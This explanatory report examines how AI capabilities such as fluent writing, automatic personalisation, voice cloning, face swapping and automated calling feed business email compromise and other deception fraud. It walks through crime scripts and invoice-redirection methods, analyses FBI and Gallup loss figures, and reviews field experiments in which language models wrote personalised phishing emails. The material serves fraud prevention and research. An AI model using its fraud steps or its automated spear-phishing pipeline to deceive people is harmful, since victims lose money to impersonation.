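# How narrow AI capabilities enable large-scale fraud by deception

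## How payment fraud by deception works and what counts as a narrow capability

Social engineering fraud is theft in which a criminal deceives the victim into making a payment or handing over access. The criminal doesn't need to break into a bank, because the account holder, or an employee with authority over the account, sends the money. The practice is older than computers, and victims now report losing billions of dollars a year to it. Criminals have recently begun using artificial intelligence (AI) to write and translate messages, imitate voices and faces, and sometimes hold the conversation with the victim.

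In an invented example, an accounts clerk at a garden-furniture company receives an emailed request one afternoon, in the finance director's name, to pay €48,000 to a new timber supplier before the bank's five o'clock cut-off. The director is at a trade fair abroad, which the email mentions, and knows nothing about the request. The clerk replies asking for an invoice and receives one within minutes. Then a caller whose voice she recognises as the director's thanks her and asks her to keep the purchase quiet until both sides have signed. She enters the payment, a colleague approves it, and by six the money has passed through accounts in two other countries.

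### The steps of the fraud

Criminologists analyse such a crime with a crime script, a step-by-step account of what the offender has to do, and use it to look for points where someone could interrupt the crime. The clerk's case has six steps. First, the criminals chose as their target a company that bought abroad and had a clerk who could start payments and a director whose travels were public. Second, they made contact by email. Third, they established a false identity by using the director's name on the message and then imitating his voice. Fourth, they held a conversation, producing an invoice on request and keeping up the pressure. Fifth, they got the payment authorised, which required two employees and the bank. Sixth, they moved the money out of reach before anyone spoke to the real director.

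This kind of fraud is usually called business email compromise (BEC), in which a criminal uses a hijacked or imitated business email account to redirect or request a payment. Choosing the target used to be the slow part, because someone had to work out by hand whom to deceive, whom to imitate and what pretext would be believable. According to *Describing attacks with crime script analysis*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, criminals mostly targeted larger businesses because of this work.

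The conversation occupies a fraudster for as long as it lasts, and much of the persuasion happens during it. Triantafyllopoulos, Spiesberger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vishing*, a survey of telephone fraud, that a caller can adapt to each reply while the victim has no time to step back and think.

The final step depends on accomplices. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* (Leclerc and Morgenthaler, 2023) reviewed 19 studies of online crimes as different as phishing, romance scams and ransomware. Three elements recurred: communicating with the victim, recruiting helpers, and using money mules, people who let stolen money pass through their accounts. All but two of the studies came from a literature search that ended in December 2021, before today's kind of chatbot existed, so the pattern arose without them.

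OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) divides the pattern more coarsely, into a ping (outreach), a zing (emotional pressure) and a sting (the extraction of money). The finer division is useful because a tool can make one step easy without making the next any easier.

### Five capabilities and where they fit

A narrow capability is the ability to do one kind of task, such as copying a voice. Five of them matter most for payment fraud.

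| Capability | What the software does | Step it mainly serves | In the clerk's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writing and translation | Produces natural text in a language the criminal may not know | Making contact, holding the conversation | An email without odd phrasing |
| Automatic personalisation | Collects facts about a person and fits the message to them | Choosing a target, making contact | The mention of the trade fair |
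| Voice cloning | Produces new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of that person | Establishing a false identity | The telephone call |
| Synthetic video | Generates or alters video so that a person appears to say or do what they did not | Establishing a false identity | None, though a video call could have replaced the telephone call |
| Automated conversation | Answers the victim in text or speech without a human operator | Holding the conversation | The quick reply about the invoice |

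None of the five capabilities moves money. They affect authorisation only through what the clerk and her colleague believe. The table also leaves out forged paperwork because a passable false invoice never required AI, although OpenAI has found scammers generating images of passports and legal notices.

Writing and personalisation both come from large language models, AI systems trained on text that can write, translate and hold a conversation. The two are worth separating because a well-written email can go unchanged to ten thousand people, while spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to each recipient, requires research on each one. Cisco Talos argue that once software does that research, criminals can shift from large frauds against a few companies to smaller frauds against many. This argument is based on the steps in the fraud, not on measurement, but it suggests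 that any saving would have to come from automating the research.

Automated conversation can run as text in a messaging app or as speech on the telephone. An automated caller repeats three steps: speech recognition turns the victim's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built such a caller from commercially available services for a controlled experiment. Much of their engineering went into cutting delay, since a long pause before each answer would reveal that the caller was a machine. They used stock voices and did not imitate anyone in particular, so a case that involves an automated caller does not necessarily involve a cloned voice.

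### How a voice is cloned and a face is swapped

Voice cloning builds on text-to-speech, the technology that reads written text aloud. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, describe the usual chain of parts. A speaker encoder turns a recording of the person into a list of numbers representing their voice. An acoustic model uses those numbers and any written text to work out, moment by moment, how the sentence should sound. A vocoder turns the result into audible speech. Developers train the system beforehand on recordings of many people, so it has learned how voices differ and needs only a short sample of a new one, whereas older methods needed many recordings of each speaker. In tests described in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), likeness improved with sample length up to about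 four seconds and then levelled off. The list of numbers can also be used to generate speech in another language, as in *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), so a fraudster can imitate someone in a language that person has never spoken.

A criminal could also have made the call to the clerk using voice conversion, in which software changes the speaker's voice into another person's. *X-VC* (2026) presents a streaming version, which a live call requires. Conversion still needs a person to speak, but cloning can be combined with automated conversation because a clone reads out any text it receives, including text from a language model.

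How convincing a cloned voice is depends on who is listening and what they are listening for. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Those listeners knew that some of the voices might be artificial, whereas a clerk with a deadline has no such warning. But the clerk may know well how the director speaks, and many cloning systems still reproduce rhythm and emotion less faithfully than the basic sound of a voice.

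*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines face swapping as transferring the identity of one face to another while preserving the second face's pose, expression, lighting and background. In the original deepfake method, developers train one encoder, a network that compresses a picture of a face into a compact description, on pictures of both people. They also train a separate decoder for each person, a network that draws that person's face from the description. Because the two people share an encoder, the description comes to hold what their faces have in common, such as a turn of the head or an open mouth, and each decoder adds its own person's features. To make the swap, the software encodes a frame of the actor and passes the description to the other person's decoder, which draws that person with the actor's expression. This early method needed new training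 for every pair of faces. Many newer methods avoid that by using a face-recognition network to extract the identity from a picture.

The swap also has to be fast enough for a live video call. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, reached 20 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card, with stable results in videos up to ten minutes long. They saved computation by regenerating only the area around the face.

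Synthetic video, often called deepfake video, includes face swapping, footage of people who do not exist, and reenactment, which animates a picture of someone with another person's movements. Face swapping does not change the sound, so an impostor on a video call has to deal with the voice separately.

### A narrow capability is not the same as a narrow system

A scammer can get a narrow capability from either a narrow or a general-purpose system. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) introduces a narrow system, ZONOS3-Mini, which only turns text into speech in a sampled voice and runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system that can write programs or explain a tax form, but a scammer who uses it only to translate messages is using a narrow capability that a dedicated translation program might also have provided.

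This seems to be the common pattern. An investigator at OpenAI has said that most scam activity fits AI into an existing playbook, with scammers using it to write faster, translate into more languages and automate routine work. OpenAI sees mainly what people do with its own products and benefits from a modest account of their misuse, but the description agrees with the older crime scripts. Broader models can also absorb narrow capabilities. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* adds cloning, which once required a separate program, to a model that already generates sound and pictures together.

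It is therefore useful to classify each case by the task the software did, regardless of what else it could have done. Automated conversation is the hardest task to classify as narrow. Unlike a translation program, a program that has to answer whatever a suspicious clerk might ask needs a good deal of general competence, even if its only purpose is to keep her talking.

### Sufficient, necessary and marginal

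People who say that AI "enabled" a fraud can mean three quite different things.

A capability is sufficient if a criminal can carry out the fraud using only that capability and ordinary criminal means, such as an email address, a telephone line and a mule's bank account. If the clerk had received no email, only the call in the director's voice, and had still paid, voice cloning alone would have been sufficient.

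A capability is necessary if the fraud could not happen without it. A criminal who speaks no Dutch, and knows nobody who does, may need machine translation to deceive a Dutch clerk. But a capability that one offender needs may not be necessary for that type of fraud, since a better-connected gang could hire a Dutch speaker. Impersonating a chief executive does not require a cloned voice either. *Fraud against businesses both online and offline* analyses a sample of such frauds that Dutch businesses reported in 2016, of which 95% came by email and 5% by telephone.

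The marginal contribution of a capability is the difference it makes compared with doing without it. If, in a hypothetical trial, two clerks in a hundred pay after an email alone and five in a hundred pay after an email and a call in a cloned voice, the call adds three payments per hundred clerks. A capability can also contribute by saving money, as when two clerks in a hundred still pay but the messages cost a tenth as much to write. Single cases are a poor guide to the marginal contribution because the same fraud can't be rerun without the capability. A case can show that the capability was sufficient on that occasion, but estimating its marginal contribution takes an experiment or at least a fair comparison.

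### Why the check must travel by another route

The clerk in the example made a limited check by asking for an invoice, but the criminals who had sent the request sent the invoice too. If she had replied to ask whether the email was genuine, they would have answered that as well. The incoming phone call looked like confirmation from a second source, but the criminals had also made that call.

A request therefore has to be verified through an independent channel, which is a means of contact that the person making the request did not supply and does not control. This is usually a callback, in which the clerk calls the supposed sender on a number she obtained before the request and independently of it. Cisco Talos' *The democratisation of business email compromise fraud* also advises calling a known number and ignoring the one in the suspicious email. How often callbacks stop payments in practice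 is an empirical question, but their logic does not depend on how good the imitation is, because copying the director's voice perfectly does not by itself enable a fraudster to answer the director's telephone.

Messages on two different channels can come from the same criminals. LevelBlue SpiderLabs, a security research team cited in BetaNews' *BEC attacks up 15 percent in 2025 and getting more sophisticated*, observed criminals swapping contact details and moving victims from email to text messages or messaging apps. A victim who has followed such a move may mistake the messages on the second channel for independent confirmation of the first.

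Computer security has a stricter version of the idea for logging in, called out-of-band authentication. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, require a second channel separate from the one in use. Both channels may end on the same device if it does not leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. The guidelines rule out email because a password alone may open a mailbox and because attackers can intercept or reroute messages in transit. They were not written for payments, but a finance department that confirms one email with another has the same problem. Before relying on a phone number, NIST advises checking for warning signs such as a recent SIM change or a transfer of the number to another operator, since either could mean that someone else now receives the director's calls.

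## Business email compromise and what the loss figures show

In many cases of business email compromise (BEC), the criminals change only the bank account that receives a payment. The supplier is real, the goods have arrived and the customer owes the money, whereas the clerk in the invented example paid a supplier that did not exist.

### How criminals redirect an invoice

The criminals first need a believable email address. They may take over a real mailbox, often by luring its owner into typing a password on a false login page, or register an address that differs from the real one by a letter or a hyphen. Taking over a mailbox is more work, but it lets them read the owner's correspondence and write from the genuine address, so a clerk who checks the sender's address finds nothing wrong. A lookalike address requires no break-in, but the criminals must find out some other way who supplies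 whom. Some read the mail in a hijacked account and write to the customer from a lookalike address, so that the replies come to them and the account's owner notices nothing.

Old emails show who sends invoices, on what day and for how much, and who approves them. The criminals wait until a real invoice is due, then send a copy of it, or a short note in the same email thread, saying that the supplier has changed banks. The order number, amount and signature are correct. The customer's accounts department enters the new account number and pays. The fraud may go unnoticed until the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, and by then the criminals have moved the money.

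The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public and publishes yearly totals. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines BEC to include fraud against private individuals as well as businesses, and fraud through hijacked phone numbers and video-meeting accounts as well as email. People buying a house are exposed because they make one very large transfer to a firm they hardly know. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri received wire instructions for over $1.3 million in an email that seemed to come from the title company handling the sale. The account in the instructions belonged to the victim of a separate scam, whom criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account, but the banks were by then on the alert and recalled the money. Since the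 criminals used one account for two such different victims, they probably find accounts harder to get than plausible emails.

Some business email compromise scams don't involve an invoice. A woman interviewed for the Gallup study *United States of Scams* (2026) said that on the day her father was issuing payroll, he received an email in an employee's name asking him to change the employee's bank details. He was busy and did it immediately.

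Of the five capabilities described earlier, fluent writing and translation fits this fraud best, and a language model could also help a criminal search a stolen mailbox. But the fraud requires little writing, and criminals who have real correspondence can take the wording, tone and pretext from it.

### A $120 million fraud without AI

One of the largest known BEC frauds took place between 2013 and 2015. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian maker of computer hardware and opened accounts for it at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described the scheme in *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison For Theft* without naming the companies. Bloomberg's *Scammer Gets Five Years for $120 Million Theft From Facebook and Google* identified the victims as Facebook and Google, and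 CyberScoop identified the manufacturer as Quanta, which built servers for both.

Employees and agents of Facebook and Google received emails that appeared to come from Quanta's staff, with instructions to send the money they owed to the Latvian and Cypriot accounts. Both companies regularly did millions of dollars of business with Quanta, so large payments to a firm of that name were routine. The name on the new accounts also matched the name on the bills.

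Rimasauskas arranged for the banks to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters to explain such large transfers. The documents bore false company stamps and what appeared to be the signatures of the victims' executives. He then quickly moved the money to accounts in several countries, including Slovakia, Hungary and Hong Kong.

Rimasauskas took $99 million from Facebook and $23 million from Google, according to CyberScoop. Lithuanian police arrested him in 2017, and he pleaded guilty in New York to one count of wire fraud. In December 2019 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay about $26.5 million in restitution. Both companies had recovered most of their money by then, according to Computing's *US court jails scammer who fleeced Facebook and Google out of $120m*.

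Nothing in the prosecutors' account involved AI. Today a language model could draft the emails and an image generator could help with the stamps, but those were probably not the hard parts. Rimasauskas needed a company with the right name, bank accounts that would accept tens of millions of dollars, and knowledge of who owed money to whom. The case shows that BEC doesn't require AI, even on the largest scale. One old case can't show whether AI makes the fraud cheaper to commit or opens it to less skilled criminals.

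### BEC losses from 2022 to 2025

If AI had greatly increased the profits of BEC, the yearly totals might reflect it. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so 2022 can serve as the last year before generative AI (AI that produces text, sound or images) came into wide use. In the table below, the 2022 figures come from a summary in the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Federal Bureau of Investigation Internet Crime Report 2022*, and the later ones come from the FBI's 2025 report. The averages are losses divided by complaints.

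| Year | BEC complaints to IC3 | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21,832 | Over $2.7 billion | About $124,000 |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Losses from business email compromise (BEC) were less than 13% higher in 2025 than in 2022, and US consumer prices rose by roughly a tenth over those years. The Atlanta Fed's *Reports to FBI of Internet Fraud Surged in 2022* (2023) noted that BEC losses had also increased from 2021 to 2022.

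Losses from other kinds of fraud grew much faster than BEC losses. Total losses reported to IC3 doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Investment fraud losses rose from $3.31 billion in 2022, according to SC Magazine's *Three takeaways from the FBI's 2022 Internet Crime Report*, to $8.65 billion in 2025. BEC's share of all reported losses therefore fell from about 26% to about 15%.

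These figures are evidence against generative AI having caused a very large increase in BEC by 2025. They can't show that it had no effect, because nobody knows what the losses would have been without it. Companies may have tightened their payment controls just as the emails improved. Criminals may have stolen about the same amount with less work, a marginal contribution from AI that wouldn't appear in victims' total losses. Or the criminals who gained most from AI may have focused on investment fraud instead.

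The 10% rise in 2025 is hard to interpret too. People aged 60 or over reported about two-thirds of the increase, $183 million of $276 million. That might mean there were more private victims, such as house buyers, although the FBI notes that some of these people were reporting on behalf of a business. The average loss fell two years in a row, but only back to about its 2022 level. The fall would fit Cisco Talos's argument that automated research lets criminals commit smaller frauds against more victims, but a few big cases can also move the average. One fraud the size of Rimasauskas's would add about 4% to the 2025 total.

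### The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time for 2025. The table compares losses in those complaints with total losses in each of the categories closest to payment fraud by deception.

| Category | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints to IC3 | 22,364 | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |
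| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| BEC | 135 | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| "Distress" calls in a relative's voice | No separate count | Over $5 million | No separate total | Not calculable |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |

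The FBI treats distress calls as a kind of confidence fraud, so the $19 million probably already includes the $5 million.

Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI-related losses, while BEC, which includes cases where a cloned executive orders a transfer, made up about 3%. This is partly because investment fraud is the largest category, but the share of its losses related to AI is also seven times that of BEC. Cases involving cryptocurrency accounted for between 74% and 83% of AI-related losses, depending on which of two tables in the FBI's report one uses.

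Because those tables disagree, their figures should be treated as approximate. There is also a larger gap in the breakdown by crime type. IC3 gives each complaint exactly one type, yet the AI-related complaints listed by type add up to only 13,496, with losses of about $799 million. Another 8,868 AI-related complaints, with losses of about $95 million, are missing from the breakdown. Including them could change some of the percentages but not the general picture for BEC, since the AI-related share of BEC losses would be about 4% even if the whole $95 million belonged there.

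The average loss in an AI-related BEC complaint was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for BEC as a whole. AI may have helped the criminals ask for more, or companies may investigate large losses more thoroughly and so be more likely to find and report the use of AI. With only 135 AI-related complaints, a few very large losses could also account for the difference.

### How the AI label goes wrong

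IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. The label therefore depends mostly on what victims noticed or believed, and chose to write down.

Victims will miss much of the AI use in these frauds. An accounts clerk who receives a well-written email cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote it, and she has no reason to wonder, since genuine suppliers also write good emails. Nor can she tell whether a criminal used AI to translate the message or research the company. Cloned voices and synthetic faces are easier to suspect, because a victim can later ask the real person whether they made the call. The figures therefore probably understate the use of AI in written messages more than the use of voice cloning, and BEC is mainly a written fraud.

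The label can also include cases where the fraudster did not use AI. A victim who has read about voice cloning may conclude that a caller used it when the caller was merely a good mimic. Someone who put money into a fictitious fund run by "AI trading software" would naturally mention AI in the complaint, and the complaint would fit IC3's definition even if the fraudster had used no AI. This could matter for investment fraud in particular, which accounts for most of the labelled losses, but the published totals do not separate cases where fraudsters used AI from cases where they only claimed to offer it.

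The true total for AI-enabled fraud in 2025 is probably higher than the $893 million labelled as such, because AI-written text easily escapes notice, but $893 million is not a guaranteed minimum. Commentary on the figures has tended to consider only the missed cases. SecureWorld (2026), in *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, called the total "a floor, not a ceiling". The FBI reasons that many victims must not realise how far AI was involved, because AI-related investment losses were $632 million while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. The gap between those figures does not show this, since it would be the same whether the rest of the losses involved a lot of unnoticed AI or very little.

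The FBI's total includes all the money lost in complaints that mention AI, so even if every complaint is labeled correctly, the total doesn't show how much of the loss AI caused. Suppose a man sees a synthetic video of a celebrity recommending an investment, then spends three months talking to a human swindler who persuades him to send $200,000. The whole $200,000 counts as AI-related, but without the video he might have lost nothing, or he might have clicked on a different advertisement and lost the same amount.

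### Gallup's survey and the Consumer Federation's estimate

A survey can reach people who never complain to the FBI. In January and February 2026, Gallup asked 5,173 US adults whether anyone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. The respondents came from a panel that Gallup recruits mainly by calling random telephone numbers. Of the 472 people who described a scam, about 12% said it had included AI or a deepfake, with a margin of error of up to 5.2 percentage points.

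Gallup's 12% is well above the 2.2% of IC3 complaints that carry the AI label. Gallup asked every victim directly about AI, whereas an IC3 complaint counts only if it mentions AI. Asking directly picks up cases where the victim would not have thought to mention AI, but it also invites guesses, and Gallup warns that victims may find AI difficult to detect. Gallup also counted only successful scams on households, with a median loss of $500, while IC3 takes complaints from companies too, and complaints about crimes such as extortion and data theft. Gallup's 12% is a share of scams, not of money lost, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.3% figure for IC3 losses.

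Gallup also estimated that American adults lost about $68 billion to scams of every kind. It multiplied the share of adults who said they had personally lost money (5.8%) by the adult population (about 267 million) and the average loss ($4,371). The average is the least reliable of these figures because a few very large losses pull it far above what most victims lost, so Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Banks, telephone companies and Meta helped pay for the study, but Gallup published its method and questions, so readers can judge the result.

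The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) reached a much higher figure, $148.2 billion, by a simpler method. The federation, an association of consumer groups, multiplied the $20.877 billion reported to IC3 by 7.1. The multiplier comes from a 2017 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which about 14% of victims of financial fraud had reported it to law enforcement. The federation reasoned that if one victim in seven reports, the true loss is about seven times the reported loss.

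The federation's method overstates total losses because large losses are more likely than small ones to reach the authorities. Gallup found that victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to the Federal Trade Commission or another federal body, compared with 20% of scams of $2,000 or more. For example, if nine people lose $500 each, a tenth loses $50,000, and only the tenth reports it, the reporting rate is 10%. The federation's method would multiply the reported $50,000 by ten and estimate a loss of $500,000, although the real total is $54,500.

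The estimate could also be too low, because some people who go to the police never file a complaint with IC3, so fewer than 14% of victims may appear in its figures. The federation calls its multiplier conservative and cites studies that found reporting rates of only 4% or 5%. But the 2017 survey asked individuals about fraud, and the federation applies the result to everything in IC3's total, including ransomware and BEC. It turns $3.05 billion of BEC losses into $21.6 billion by assuming that a company that has lost a six-figure payment is as unlikely to report it as a person who has lost $100 to a fake online shop.

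The two estimates are closer than they look, because Gallup left out businesses. The federation's figure for online fraud alone is $125.6 billion. Removing BEC brings it to about $104 billion, near the top of Gallup's interval. Individuals therefore plausibly lose several times the reported amount, but neither method can establish the multiple.

Neither estimate is much help in measuring AI's role in these losses. The federation multiplied IC3's $893 million in AI-related losses by 7.1, the same factor it used for total losses, to get $6.3 billion in AI-enabled losses. AI's share therefore stayed at 4.3%, and all the errors in the label remained. The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), also wrongly describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the national total of $148.2 billion, which already includes it.

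### Why vendor surveys carry less weight

Companies that sell fraud protection also publish surveys, and their numbers are often larger. In *AI-powered scams drove surge in fraud attempts during 2025*, Çelebi (2026) reports on a survey of 10,000 people by the security company F-Secure that put the number of American scam victims at 40 million. Gallup's estimate for 2025 was 15 million. A larger sample does not make the higher number more reliable if the sample is less representative or the definition of a victim is looser. Survey designers choose whom to ask, which period to cover and whether an attempt counts as an attack, and a company selling protection has an interest in choices that produce a high figure.

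Surveys about deepfake losses also depend on respondents knowing whether a voice or face was artificial. Even forewarned listeners often got this wrong in the experiment that Sun and colleagues describe, and an executive answering a survey about last year's incidents usually has less information than those listeners had.

The sample of AI scams is also small. Twelve per cent of Gallup's 472 cases is about 57 scams, and that includes every use of AI that the victims thought they had noticed. Losses varied so much that Gallup could only estimate the total for all scams at between $33 billion and $114 billion. An average based on 57 cases would be even less reliable, and a vendor that gives a single dollar figure for deepfake losses would need a very large random sample to do better.

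## The Berlin field experiment on automatically personalised phishing

A field experiment can estimate how much AI adds to phishing by sending different emails to comparable people and counting how many respond. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) did this with 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, although most of the team worked in Berlin and Bochum. It tested whether software could do the research that spear phishing requires, and whether people would click more often as a result.

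Few researchers had tested automatically personalised phishing on real inboxes, since doing so means deceiving people with facts about their own lives. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, cites ethical concerns about testing such emails on their intended targets and relies on study participants' opinions instead.

### Four kinds of email

The experiment compared generic emails with personalised ones, and human writers with language models. For the human-written generic email, the team adapted a password-reset message from the university's earlier security training. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other generic email, which invited recipients to take a survey about communication at the university. A senior phishing researcher wrote 100 personalised emails, spending five minutes reading about each recipient and two minutes writing each email.

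Software produced the other personalised emails. It searched the web for each address, condensed the results into a short profile, picked a fictitious sender likely to interest that person and wrote the message, usually something like a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate. The team ran small, openly available language models on its own hardware, because a criminal who wanted to stay hidden might avoid a commercial provider.

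The experiment took place within the university's compulsory phishing training, and the administration, the staff council and the data protection officers approved it. Employees received a warning beforehand and an explanation afterwards. The researchers read the emails before sending them and removed four with unsuitable content. Anyone who clicked reached a page that explained the exercise. The team did not ask for individual consent, arguing that the training would have sent phishing emails anyway. They counted clicks without recording who clicked, so that no employee could get into trouble, but this also meant nobody could withdraw. They have not published their program.

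### Personalisation raised the click rate and fluent writing did not

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by software | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9%. Czybik and colleagues report a rate of 10.0% for the automatically personalised emails, but they calculated it from the number of emails sent and the other rates from the number delivered.

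The gap between the two generic emails is well within what chance could produce, so having a model write the text added nothing measurable. But the two emails had different subjects and the human-written one was already competent, so we can infer little from the comparison about how much a model would help a criminal who writes bad German. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary of earlier work, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) found that model-written phishing emails did about as well as human-written ones at a large organisation, and a study of several companies found that model-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones.

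Personalisation made a clear difference, and a criminal would benefit whichever part of it worked, but the experiment does not show which part did. The software chose the subject and the sender as well as the personal details. Some of the effect may have come from the subject, because an invitation to a conference is more appealing than a request to reset a password.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails at four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a named colleague and a shared project. Each extra level made the emails only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and raised by 28% the odds that someone would say they'd open the link. Correct details helped, but wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were phishing and only said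 what they would do.

The human researcher in Braunschweig did much better than the software with the same public information. The researcher's success rate is imprecise because it comes from one writer and 99 recipients, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%. Czybik and colleagues treat it as an upper bound for better models, but those models might exceed what one person did in seven minutes. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT already produced better profiles than the local models had.

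### Which multiple to believe

The study's main result has been published as three different multiples. The first three rows of this table show how they seem to have been calculated.

| Multiple | Calculation | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost triples" | 10.0 ÷ 3.7 = 2.7 | Software-personalised emails with the model's generic email |
| 2.74 | 10.8 ÷ 3.9 | All personalised emails, including the human-written ones, with all generic emails |
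| 2.4 | 10.0 ÷ 4.1 | Software-personalised emails with the human-written generic email |
| 1.8 (not published) | 10.4 ÷ 5.9 | Software-personalised with generic emails, only among people with public information |

The figure of 2.4 comes from *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release by BIFOLD, the authors' institute in Berlin. In the paper, 2.4 is instead the human writer's advantage over the software.

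The unpublished figure is the fairest of the four because it compares only employees about whom the software found information online. The software could personalise emails only for these 4,010 people, whereas most recipients of generic emails were people about whom it had found nothing. Among recipients of generic emails, 32 of the 547 employees with public information clicked (5.9%), compared with 3.6% of the others. The team assigned emails at random within the group with public information, so comparing people inside that group removes this difference. Within the group, personalisation multiplied clicks by about 1.8, with a margin of error from roughly 1.25 to 2.5. This is still a real effect, but smaller than any of the headline figures.

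BIFOLD argues that the true effect is larger, because the models were simple and the employees had been trained and warned. Click rates would probably be higher elsewhere, but the ratio of personalised to generic click rates might not be. Training mostly teaches people to spot generic phishing, and similar password emails had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0% in two exercises at the same university in 2024. If untrained people click more on both kinds of email, personalisation might add less.

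The paper's cost figures are also inconsistent. The team spent $20 on web searches and estimated about $100 for 50 hours on a rented graphics processor, a total of $120 for 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each. Elsewhere the paper gives a budget of $150 for the 3,310 people who received them, or about 4.5 cents each. The smaller number of recipients explains part of the difference, since $120 divided by 3,310 is 3.6 cents, but the paper doesn't explain the other $30. Both figures are far below the cost of seven minutes of an expert's time, and neither includes the work of building the program. For comparing capabilities, the cost per click matters more than the cost per email.

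### More public information, fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of the profile the software had written about them. The last column combines the two generic emails.

| Profile | Clicks on emails personalised by software | Clicks on generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

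Employees with long profiles clicked on personalised emails half as often as other employees, and hardly more often than they clicked on generic ones. The researchers suggest that the models repeated the facts when given a few, but paraphrased and drifted off the subject when given many. The typical email did reuse slightly less of a long profile, 17% of its words compared with 18% for a short or medium one, but this difference seems too small to halve the click rate.

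Another possibility is that people with long profiles are often established academics who get unwanted conference invitations every week. They would be wary of that pretext but no better than anyone else at spotting a false password reset, which would fit the table. The study did not record people's positions, so its data cannot test this, and each generic figure is based on only 10 or 12 clicks.

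### Why another experiment reached 54%

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, report much higher click rates from a test on 101 people. Fully automated emails and an email written by human experts each had a click rate of 54%, compared with 56% for automated emails that a person had checked and 12% for a control email adapted from ordinary spam. By this measure, software matched the human experts, which it had not done in Braunschweig.

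However, 14 of 26 people clicked in one group and 13 of 24 in the other. These samples are too small to rule out a difference of 25 percentage points in either direction, so the tie is compatible with the 14-point gap in Braunschweig.

The expert emails were also written differently. In Braunschweig the researcher wrote a separate email to each person, whereas Heiding and colleagues wrote one email inviting students to apply for research projects and sent it to everyone in the group. They therefore found a tie between individually tailored AI emails and a single well-aimed human one. If anything, this suggests that a good offer can work as well as personal details when the recipients are alike. A formatting mistake in 11 of the 24 expert emails also turned a large block of text into a link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The difference may be chance,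 but it shows how easily the result could have come out differently.

Recruitment probably explains much of the gap between 10% and 54%. Heiding and colleagues found volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists, paid them $5 or donated it, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The volunteers named their university and field when they signed up, which helped the software find the right person. The emails then offered things that students and researchers might well want. The Braunschweig employees had not volunteered and had been warned to delete anything suspicious. Heiding and colleagues also used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

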